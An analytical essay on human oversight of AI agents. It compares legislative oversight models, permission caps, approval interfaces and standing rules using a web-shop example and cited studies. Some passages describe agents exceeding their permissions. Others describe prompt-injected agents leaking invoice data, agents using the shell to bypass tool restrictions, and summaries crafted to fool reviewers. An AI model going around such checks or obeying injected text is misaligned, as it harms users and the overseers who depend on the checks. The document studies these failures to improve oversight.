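The model also assumes that the agent already knows the situation. Ball and Gao (2024) show that if the agent has to spend effort finding out, the principal may want to leave a gap in the middle of the permitted set, because an agent that cannot choose a safe middle value has more reason to learn whether a higher or lower one is right. For an AI agent, the comparable effort might be reading more files before acting, although it is unclear whether current models respond to permissions in this way.

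Evidence from governments and firms is mixed. Studies of legislatures often treat divided government, in which different parties control the legislature and the executive, as a sign that principal and agent have different aims. Anesi and Seidmann cite one 2002 study that found legislatures gave less discretion under divided government and another from the same year that did not. There is stronger evidence that principals delegate more under uncertainty, including a finding that firms in riskier environments are more likely to decentralize decisions.

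### Setting a boundary without knowing the odds

To compute the 21% cap, the owner had to know how likely each situation was. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows the range of situations but not their probabilities, and who wants to minimize her worst-case loss.

A cap does not help her. With a lean of 9 points, the 21% cap reduces the average loss from 0.090 to 0.054, but the worst-case loss is still 0.090. That loss occurs whenever the agent chooses freely, and also when the right discount is 30% but the agent can set only 21%. He and colleagues prove that no other fixed set does better. The principal should grant full discretion if *b* is at most 0.5, and none if it is larger.

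The owner can do better by choosing the permitted set at random. Suppose the agent is biased 15 points upwards. The owner requires a discount of 7.5% with probability 1/3 and permits anything from 15 to 30% with probability 2/3. Mixing the two reduces the worst expected loss from 0.250 to 0.188, because the fixed discount does badly when the right discount is high and the permitted range does badly when it is low.

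The best random rule always permits one low default, never permits the values just above it, and usually adds a range of higher values whose endpoints vary. It lowers the worst expected loss further, to 0.166. At a lean of 9 points, it lowers that loss only from 0.090 to 0.081, which hardly seems worth the trouble of a rule that changes at random. An advantage of the rule is that the principal needs to know only an upper limit on the lean.

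*Friend or Foe* (2025) considers an AI that wants either to help its user or to hurt them, when the user cannot tell which. The paper examines how to limit the damage by restricting both what the AI may decide and what information it receives. In Holmström's model, even a badly biased agent prefers a higher discount when the right discount is higher, so its choices still carry some information, whereas a hostile agent's choices may carry none.

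### Delegating every problem or only one kind

A permission boundary limits what an agent may do within one kind of decision. The operator must also choose which kinds of decision to hand over. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should delegate to an AI agent without knowing its beliefs and aims for certain. They consider how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its aims are to the person's, and its reach, meaning the range of options and problems it has access to.

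A principal must meet strict conditions to hand over every possible problem to an agent. Even if the agent shares her aims, she must trust its judgement completely, which means that whenever she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must come to expect the same. If their aims may differ, the condition is stricter. Whenever she would prefer one option to another after seeing the agent's beliefs and aims in full and updating her own beliefs accordingly, the agent must prefer it too.

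The proof constructs a decision problem from any disagreement between the principal and the agent. If the agent would rank two options differently from the principal, the principal might face a choice between exactly those two, and that choice might matter only when the agent has the beliefs and aims that cause the disagreement. Delegating it would leave her worse off, so she cannot be willing to delegate everything.

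For a particular kind of problem, much less agreement is enough to make delegation safe. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet that pays $1 if it rains. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50% and does not yet know the bet's price. She believes that the agent is far too cautious, and will say 60% when rain is certain and 40% when it is certain to stay dry. If the bet costs 50 cents, the agent buys it if it will rain and refuses it if it won't, which she could not have done herself. At 10 cents the agent always buys the bet and at 90 cents it never does, just as she would have. She therefore never loses by delegating. Yet if the bet costs 90 cents and she hears the agent say 60%, she will think it was wrong to refuse, because she believes it says 60% only when rain is certain.

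Greater reach can make up for different aims. In another of their examples, Alice can choose whether to open any of three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three and two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice earns 0.67 on average and Bob earns 1.90. Even if Bob kept a fee of 1 for himself against Alice's wishes, she would still do better by letting him play. But an agent with access to the live database can also make mistakes that someone who edits only templates cannot, and Herrmann and colleagues note that reach can become a reason against delegating when it includes worse options.

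The contrast between the two results depends partly on what "every problem" includes. The strict condition covers any choice that one could construct from the available options, including very artificial ones. The shop's owner only needs the agent to do well on the problems that come up in her shop. So the result is a good argument against permanently switching off approval for all tasks, but a much weaker one against doing so for template edits.

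The framework also assumes that both parties have consistent beliefs and aims and choose whatever maximizes their expected benefit. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks, whose behaviour may depend on context. They argue that if delegating everything is difficult even with a perfectly consistent agent, it must be more difficult with an opaque one. This argument seems right for their negative result but gives less support to the positive one, because an agent whose aims shift with context may do well on most template edits but behave differently when a page contains something unusual.

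Their method for scoring agents covers only single choices to accept or reject a gamble, whereas an agent's task is a sequence of actions. The method also compares only delegating a problem with keeping it, and no options in between. In the discount example with a lean of 9 points, an owner using that comparison would keep the decision (0.083) rather than delegate it (0.090), and would miss the capped option, which is lower than both at 0.054.

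Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by sometimes delegating, sometimes deciding herself, and comparing the results. They add that this trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Trial and error would suit the discounts, which the owner can correct the following week, better than the bulk emails.

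## How legislatures and managers supervise those they delegate to

A permission boundary limits what an agent may do without asking, but the shop's owner still needs a way to find out what the agent did within those limits. Legislatures have the same problem on a much larger scale. The US Congress passes a law and leaves an agency to work out the detailed rules and enforce them. The agency knows more about the subject than the legislators and makes more decisions than they could read.

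### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways Congress supervises agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let affected people and groups complain, and investigates when they do. The paper argues that Congress prefers fire-alarm oversight, and that a number of political scientists had come to think by the early 1980s that Congress neglected oversight because they overlooked this kind.

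Fire alarms take legislators less effort because the people affected do the watching. They also bring up violations that matter to someone. Congress often states its goals so vaguely that a violation is hard to recognise until somebody complains, according to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of student notes on the paper. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) adds that legislators have a political motive, since fire-alarm oversight makes headlines and routine monitoring wins them few votes.

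The electoral reason doesn't apply to the shop's owner, but the other two do. Her instruction to "update the shop for autumn" is as vague as many statutes. If the agent removes last season's coats, she may realise that it should have left them on sale only when a customer asks where they went.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a patrol is a sampled audit, a check of randomly selected finished actions. Suppose the owner checks 10% of the 45 edits in each session and notices half of the bad ones she looks at. That costs $2.25 per session, compared with $22.50 for approving every edit, but she has only a 5% chance of catching any given bad edit. If the agent makes the same mistake in two edits per session, she has a 64% chance of catching it at least once in ten sessions and a 95% chance in thirty. So an audit can find a recurring fault in work she can undo, but it is almost useless against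 a single bad email.

The equivalent of a fire alarm is a complaint from a customer or employee, or a warning from monitoring software, such as a program that flags a sudden rise in unsubscribe requests.

### What a principal can learn from an alarm

An alarm helps only if the principal can tell whether to believe it. Earlier scholars tended to assume either that expert agencies mislead legislators or that oversight keeps agencies in check. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) set out to derive the conditions under which each view is right.

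A principal can watch the agent directly, or rely on reports from the agent or an informed third party. All three have drawbacks, as Lupia and McCubbins explain in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (1994). Watching directly takes time that delegation is meant to save. The agent may withhold what it knows, and the third party may have reasons to mislead the principal.

Their model begins after an agency has made a proposal. The legislature must accept it or keep the existing policy, without knowing which would serve it better. An informed party, the fire alarm, declares the proposal better or worse than the existing policy, and may be lying. With some probability, a verifier then reveals the truth. The legislature can also spend resources to investigate for itself before it decides. This is close to an approval request, where a reviewer either lets the proposed action run or leaves things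 as they are, except that the legislature also has an adviser.

In *Who Controls?* (1994), Lupia and McCubbins show that delegation can leave the principal worse off only if the proposal that is best for the agent is not best for her and she also knows too little to judge it. Her right to refuse then doesn't protect her, because she does not know when to use it.

An alarm can be informative if there is a penalty for lying, a chance that someone will verify the claim, shared interests, or visible effort. If none of these is present, the principal learns nothing from the alarm.

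*Who Controls?* illustrates the penalty with an informant who gains $8 if the principal accepts bad proposal X and $13 if she accepts bad proposal Y. If he must pay $10 for lying, he will vouch falsely for Y but not for X. When he praises a proposal, the principal can therefore rule out X, even though she can't be sure he is honest. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, the liar pays only if the verifier exposes him, but he then loses his gain too, because the principal rejects the bad proposal. With the same $10 penalty and a one in four chance of exposure, lying about X brings him $6 on average and costs him $2.50, so he would lie about both proposals.

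Visible effort can show how much a proposal matters to whoever makes it. If an agency must spend $100 to make a proposal, the principal can infer that the change is worth at least $100 to the agency. An AI agent can draft a proposal with almost no effort, so its owner learns very little when it proposes an email. She learns more from a customer who spends ten minutes writing a complaint.

It is easier to verify what software did than what a government agency did. The harness can log every tool call, so the owner can quickly check a customer's claim that the agent sent him the same email five times. She depends less on his honesty, but she still has to judge the harm herself, because the log shows which emails went out but not how they affected recipients' opinion of the shop.

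### What alarms miss

Someone also has to respond to the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that laws and procedures reduce but do not remove the need for individual legislators to intervene in agency decisions. They add that researchers know much less about these interventions than about the procedures.

More recent evidence suggests that the response depends on who complains. Bellodi's *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* examines 13 million public comments on proposed agency rules. Members of Congress were more likely to act when large numbers of people or interest groups from their own districts opposed a rule. They criticised the agency on social media, contacted it privately, or summoned its officials to testify. This supports the fire-alarm account, but it also means that members may ignore a serious complaint from a few people outside their districts.

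Sources also disagree about how much Congress relies on alarms. Brookings says Congress tends to avoid routine patrols. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) dispute the lingering view that committees are unwilling to monitor agencies, and cite several studies showing that committees spend considerable resources on it. The amount of monitoring may be changing, though. MacDonald (2023) found that one committee's hearings outside the legislative process had focused less and less on overseeing the bureaucracy, and asked whether other committees had changed in the same way.

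These findings don't necessarily conflict, because committees can monitor a great deal and still prefer alarms, and some of their monitoring is a response to complaints. Legislators also have elections to think about, so an operator can't infer the right mix of monitoring and alarms from what Congress does, and would do better to ask which harms nobody would report.

In the web shop, some of the agent's mistakes may draw complaints late or not at all. If the agent sets a price $20 too low, the customers who notice will buy the product and say nothing. If it deletes records that no one will open until the annual accounts, the complaint will come months later. People who receive an irrelevant email may unsubscribe without complaining.

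Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn against counting on an AI agent to raise the alarm, even though it knows most about what it is doing. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework proposed by Google DeepMind for handing tasks to AI agents, they note that an agent's tendency to please users and follow instructions may make it reluctant to challenge a request.

Even an alarm raised promptly and honestly may come too late. Suppose the agent is sending the wrong email to 4,000 customers at 100 a minute. If the first complaint arrives after ten minutes and the owner stops the mailing five minutes later, 2,500 customers never receive it. If the agent sends all 4,000 in the first minute, the same complaint prevents none of them. The owner can therefore make alarms more useful by slowing the mailing, which does almost no harm if it is a newsletter.

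### Control by procedure

A legislature can also control how an agency reaches its decisions. McCubbins and colleagues distinguish oversight, which means monitoring, rewarding and punishing agencies, from administrative procedures, which agencies must follow when making decisions. A US agency that wants to make a rule generally has to announce it, invite comments from the people it would affect, and give reasons for the final version.

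These steps help supervisors who could not have made the decision themselves. A judge may be unable to say whether a limit on a chemical is right, but can check whether the agency gave reasons and considered all the evidence in its record. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes this as using process to make up for missing substantive knowledge. The agency must also give its true reasons, not plausible ones invented afterwards.

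Notice also lets people raise alarms before the agent acts. In the shop, the agent could post each bulk email and its recipient list in the staff channel a day before sending it. Someone in customer service might spot that the list includes people who have unsubscribed, which the owner would probably have missed. This delays each email by a day, and it fails if the staff stop reading the notices.

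Caputo asks when people may hand the governance of AI to AI systems. He draws on US law, which requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it when delegating, and to be extremely explicit when the question is of major importance. By analogy, he suggests delegating to AI only for specific purposes. Some matters, such as critical risk thresholds or the military use of autonomous AI, might have to stay with humans, or with AI systems under close human instruction and oversight.

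He gives three examples. An AI system could research when a developer should run a full risk evaluation and propose a threshold, which an accountable human would accept or reject. It could also decide how to divide a limited budget for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, if it explains its choices and a human approves very large shifts. Companies that use AI to ration computing power among their customers might need rules on who gets how much, and the customers might need enforceable rights.

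The red-teaming example has the same weakness as the capped discount, since a bias that produces only moderate shifts would never reach the human.

Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and the law he draws on is unsettled. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that empower them. According to Caputo, the Court thought this deference gave agencies too much autonomy and too little oversight.

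The weakest part of the analogy is probably the requirement to give reasons. Caputo suggests that researchers could inspect an AI system's reasoning to get a better guarantee than human agencies can offer. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal state. The owner should therefore ask for reasons she can check without trusting the agent. For example, she can check "these 300 customers have open orders" against the order database, but she can't easily check "customers will find this useful".

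### Formal and real authority

A reviewer who must approve every action can still have very little control. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative, as Park explains in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on managers who take advice from AI. An AI system that chooses which options to present and how to frame them can gain real authority even though the managers still sign off.

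Suppose the shop's owner cannot read database commands. When the agent asks to delete records, she can approve without understanding, in which case her detection rate is zero and the agent has in effect decided. Or she can refuse everything she doesn't understand, but if 2% of deletions are unwanted, she then blocks 49 good ones for every bad one she stops. Either way, her answer does not depend on whether the deletion is a mistake. The same is true of a reviewer who could read the command but has stopped looking.

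To regain real authority, she needs information that does not come through the agent. The harness could count the records that the command would remove and show her the most recent order among them. If she expects a few hundred old records and sees 12,000, including an order from yesterday, she can confidently refuse even if she knows nothing about databases. A colleague could also read the command for her, but would then hold much of the real authority.

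The power to decide what gets proposed is harder to recover. If the agent proposes an email to all 4,000 customers, the owner can refuse, but she can't tell from the request that a version for 300 was possible. Asking for alternatives may not help much. Park tested language models on 20 management decisions with two options each, and varied the circumstances to see whether the recommendation changed. Alignment training, which tunes a model towards values its vendor has chosen, made one openly available model substantially less able to change its recommendation when circumstances changed. The tests covered advice, not tool calls, but they suggest that an owner who refuses a proposal and explains why may sometimes get much the same proposal back.

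In what Park calls "stacked delegation", managers delegate judgement to a system whose limits the vendor has set, and they remain responsible for decisions they only partly control.

### Span of control

Even a well-informed reviewer can supervise only so many agents. In management research, the span of control is the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They give no number, and research on human organisations suggests that no single number would suit every case, because the span depends on the goal and the field of work. Finding the right structure matters most for complex tasks.

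The owner's span, the number of sessions she can supervise in a day, depends on how many approval requests she answers per session and how long she spends on each. For a rough calculation, suppose she has an hour a day for requests. If she answers 50 per session at half a minute each, a session takes 25 minutes, so she can supervise 2.4 sessions a day. Her span is the same if she answers only the five outside calls but spends five minutes on each. If she spends half a minute on each of those five, her span rises to 24 sessions a day.

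Asking less often therefore lets a reviewer either supervise more agents or review each request more carefully. If a company uses all the saved time to run more agents, each email will still get only a half-minute glance. The calculation also leaves out the effort of switching between sessions. Tomašev and colleagues list that effort, along with the work of verifying long records of an agent's reasoning, among the things that make errors harder to detect.

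When a company has too many workers for one manager, it adds layers of management, and agents can work in layers too. If agent A hands a task to agent B, and B hands part of it to agent C, A may have no way to watch C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B should monitor C and send A a signed report, while A checks how well B monitors. This works only if A can trust B's checks, so they propose that an independent body certify those checks. Similar arrangements are common in government, and they have the weakness that Lupia and McCubbins identify, because the supervisor depends on a report from someone who may have reason to slant it.

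Layers of delegation also spread permissions to more agents. Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to pass on only the access that the subtask requires. If the shop's agent hires another agent to resize product photos, that second agent should not be able to reach the customer database.

### Matching the method to the action

The methods that legislatures and managers use have fairly direct counterparts for an AI agent, but each relies on something that may be missing.

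| Method | For an AI agent | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A reviewer answers before the action runs | A reviewer who is available and understands the action |
| Sampled audit | Someone checks a random share of finished actions | Faults that recur, and harm small enough to bear until someone finds them |
| Fire alarm | A customer, employee or monitoring program reports a problem | Someone who notices the harm, and someone who responds in time to limit it |
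| Notice | The agent announces an action and waits for objections | People who read the notices, and work that can wait |
| Required reasons | The agent lists the facts behind its decision | Facts that a person can check independently |
| Reversal | Someone restores the earlier state | A saved copy, and discovery before others rely on the result |

Audits and alarms are worth much more when the agent's actions can be reversed, although reversibility does not itself reveal mistakes. The owner can sometimes make an action reversible. If the harness backs up the live database before each deletion and keeps the copy for 30 days, the owner can still restore the records after a complaint on day 20. Deletions then need prior approval much less than emails do, provided that somebody would notice the missing records within 30 days.

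Tomašev and colleagues divide permissions similarly. Agents would hold standing permissions for routine work that is low-stakes and easy to reverse. In high-stakes settings, an agent would get access only when a task needs it and only until the task ends, with human approval where appropriate. This is partly to protect against outsiders who trick an agent into misusing its legitimate permissions. If an agent can email customers only during an approved mailing, a malicious instruction hidden in a product review can do less damage.

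They also propose automatic circuit breakers, which would withdraw an agent's permissions as soon as monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour, without waiting for a person. This removes the delay that makes many alarms ineffective, but it also means that every false alarm stops the agent's work. Halting the shop's newsletter by mistake would be a nuisance, while halting order confirmations on a busy Saturday could do more harm than the problem that set off the alarm.

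### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only updates a web shop would probably fall outside this class.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

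- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a human to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

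The demands for understanding and correct interpretation require more than a right to refuse, which brings overseers closer to real authority. But they concern only what overseers are able to do, so a company could give a recruiter a clear explanation, good training and a stop button, and the recruiter could still accept every ranking without reading it.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

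## What the human is asked to approve: actions, plans or standing rules

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve single requests without reading them. But it published the figures in August 2026 to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had an interest in that interpretation, and other explanations also fit.

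One reason reviewers reject plans more often than single requests is that a plan contains many decisions. If a reviewer objects to 3% of decisions and rejects any plan containing one she objects to, she will reject 39% of plans with 16 independent decisions, even if she examines them no more carefully than single requests. The comparison can reverse when rejections are counted per task. If she has a 3% chance of refusing each of the web shop's 50 requests about changes, she has a 78% chance of refusing at least one.

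Plans may also be worse than single actions, because an agent writes its plan before it knows much about what the user wants, while its later requests follow a plan the user has already corrected. Most single requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and even a perfect reviewer would approve those.

Or plans may be easier to judge than individual actions. The shop's owner knows whether she wants a newsletter, but she may not be able to read a database command. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not started, and sending a plan back with comments is a normal way to give instructions.

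The best evidence for inattention is that Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, so people can't be approving requests only because they are harmless. But that result doesn't distinguish failing to read a command from failing to understand it. Anthropic reports no similar test of plans with bad steps planted in them. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore shows that people treat the two kinds of request differently, but not that they catch more mistakes in plans.

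What a "yes" covers also differs:

| What the human approves | What the reviewer sees | What a yes settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | One command or edit | That call | What the command will change, and how it relates to earlier steps |
| Tool call with its consequences | The call, its effect and the user's original limits | That call and its stated effect | Whether the statement is right and complete |
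| Plan | The intended steps, in ordinary language | The general approach | Exact details, and whatever the agent discovers later |
| Standing rule | A class of actions, but no particular case | Future cases, if the rule is "allow" or "never" | Every case, if the rule is "ask" |

### Single tool calls

Approving one call at a time gives less exact control than it appears to, because the reviewer sees what will run but often can't reliably predict the effects.

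*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so, from February 2024 to March 2026. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent run without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effects on files.

In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval request contained a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message in case it didn't, made the replacement, and searched the file for both the old word and the new one. The script changed only a single word, but a reviewer would need to know shell scripting to see that.

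A short command such as `python3 setup.py` can hide just as much. If an agent asks to build a project that has a malicious component, the build can read the user's private login key and change their command-line settings.

Learning to spot dangerous commands helps only a little, because an agent can delete a file with `rm`, several other commands, or a line of Python. Automatic filters have the same weakness. In 52 of the reports, a filter judged a command by its text and missed its effect. In 77, the agent could use the shell to get around a restriction on its built-in tools.

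Somebody chose to publish each of these cases, so they show how approval fails but not how often. An AI agent also did much of the labelling. The researchers first labelled 100 reports by hand and later reviewed the agent's output.

Software practitioners seem to cope with permission requests by taking shortcuts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim. Some said they look mainly at the file named in the request (31.8%) or at the command or title (25.2%).

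Developers judge an action by its type, whether they expected it and whether it fits the task. Few try to work out everything it will do. About three quarters (76.6%) check more carefully when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. These habits are sensible, but none of them would catch the malicious build, because developers expect an agent to build the project.

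The type of action can also mislead people in other ways. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, yet 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. An agent gets sensitive data by reading it, so a request to "read a file" can be for access that people are more willing to grant or for access that many say they would never give.

People were also divided on deletion, which 69.2% were less likely to allow but only 23.4% ruled out. Interviewees cared whether they could get the file back, and Salerno and colleagues recommend stating in each request whether and how an action can be undone. For the shop's deletions, the request could include a note about the 30-day backup.

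### Tool calls with their consequences

A user can find out what a command will change by running it where it can't do lasting damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that keeps the agent's changes in a holding area and applies them to the real files only if the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of files that the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, instead of having to interpret the agent's commands.

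The agent can also inspect the list. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but they were still in the holding area, so a user could have rejected them.

This method doesn't work for effects outside the file system. YoloFS cannot take back a secret the agent has already read, so it asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. In the web shop, it could hold all 45 edits for a single review, but it couldn't hold any of the five outside calls.

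Even a full account of what one action does may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden instructions, and copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send the file to the auditor.

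The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who checks each of these will say yes. But the user's restriction was about the file's contents, which depend on a step the agent took earlier. Approval of single calls can't enforce such a restriction unless the reviewer remembers the earlier step and connects it to this one.

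Amounts can add up in the same way. Under a cap of 500 recipients per email, the web shop's agent could still reach all 4,000 customers with eight emails. A reviewer has to know the running total to catch this.

Hossain and colleagues built an interface that makes the connection for the reviewer. The software around the agent records what went into each file, and every new file inherits the history of the files it came from. `report.csv` therefore counts as derived from raw invoice rows, and so would any copy of it. This history remains even if the agent copied nothing sensitive, which is cautious but can cause false alarms.

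When the agent asks to send the file, the reviewer sees the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and a sentence saying that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer decides whether this is a violation, since the interface doesn't label it as one, and can open the log entries the sentence is based on.

Hossain and colleagues tested four interfaces on 80 volunteers, 20 per interface. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

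| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Plus the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plus the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement, 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points, came from giving people the facts at all. Arranging the facts around the consequence probably helped too, but this is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two interfaces was 7.9 points with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The arrangement showed no sign of helping when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, as reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface.

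The one-action rule gives a rough estimate of when the extra detail is worthwhile. Compared with a short description, the consequence interface raised the detection rate from 45% to 76%. For the shop's bulk email (*p* = 2%, *L* = $5,000), this avoids another $31 of expected loss per request. Each review takes 17 seconds longer, or about $0.28 of the reviewer's time, and reviewers wrongly refuse about six more of every hundred legitimate requests. The extra detail is therefore worthwhile unless wrongly blocking an email costs more than about $530. For a file edit (*p* = 1%, *L* = $20), it isn't worthwhile, because it avoids only $0.06 of expected loss, less than the $0.28 of added reviewer time.

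But detection rates would probably be lower in everyday use, where almost all requests are fine and reviewers have less reason to stay alert than when half of all requests are bad.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In a separate test with 120 violations, the monitoring software behind the interface flagged 107, reported that evidence was missing for six, and missed seven. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the consequence statement may be less likely to catch a violation that it leaves out.

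An attacker could target the summary itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' trust in automation. This is a good reason to take the facts from the software's own record, as Hossain and colleagues do, rather than from the agent's description of its work.

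### Plans

A plan is the best place to catch a misunderstood goal, because it shows the reviewer the whole approach before the agent has done anything. For example, the agent may plan to delete last season's coats when the shop's owner wants to hide them. But a plan doesn't specify how the agent will carry out each step.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent lets users edit its plan before it starts and asks for approval before it does anything irreversible.

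In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes if they visited four times a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, but only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

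A plan step such as "look up ticket prices" would seem reasonable and reveal neither problem, because the agent makes these choices only once it is looking at the website. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that asking the user about every such choice would be too much. They suggest listing the agent's assumptions for the user to check.

Users' goals also change after they give approval, so the approval may no longer cover what they want. Some participants added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, and others wanted a different format once they saw the result.

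*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues more generally that nobody can specify every permission in advance, because new subgoals appear during the work and circumstances change unpredictably. Suppose the web shop's owner approves a plan to delete last season's coats from the database, and the agent later finds that 40 of the records belong to customers who are still waiting for refunds. The harness can ask again if the agent tries to delete a different table, because the plan didn't mention it. But deleting the 40 records follows the plan exactly, so the harness would detect no departure that would prompt it to ask.

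The owner can reduce this risk by approving a plan with conditions, such as "delete about 300 records, none with an open refund". If the count is different or a record has an open refund, the agent has to return to her. It should then show her what has changed, as several participants in the first study wanted Magentic-UI to do when it revised a plan.

A sensible plan can also make people too confident in the result. In the second study, participants used one of three summaries to judge whether finished answers were right. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable.

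Each summary came with its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from harder questions. Participants were also reviewing completed work, not approving plans. But a plan is a description of a process, so reviewers may well make the same mistake with it. They would then reject plans that differ from what they would do themselves, and accept sensible plans that go wrong when carried out. Reviewers could therefore reject many plans and still catch few of the errors that matter.

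The third study tested an interface that linked the checklist to the agent's detailed record. Participants who correctly spotted an error took about 230 seconds, compared with 271 using the ordinary display. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which could easily be chance with 12 people. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The researchers had written the checklist by hand, following the agent's account, so it marked a requirement as met whenever the agent wrongly reported that it was. The green ticks may have been one reason for the false confidence.

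### Standing rules

A person who sets a standing rule decides before seeing a specific case. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules better protect people without professional software backgrounds. The 113 participants, all US residents, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, in which it sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans.

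Eleven of the actions were needed for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, buying $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model had reviewed the actions in advance, and participants decided only about the ten it had marked as uncertain, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

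| | Approval of each action | Automated review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules cut the number of requests but protected least against overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The time saved compared with approving each action was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants completed most of the necessary actions in all three groups.

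The rules had little effect because most of them still required the agent to ask the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

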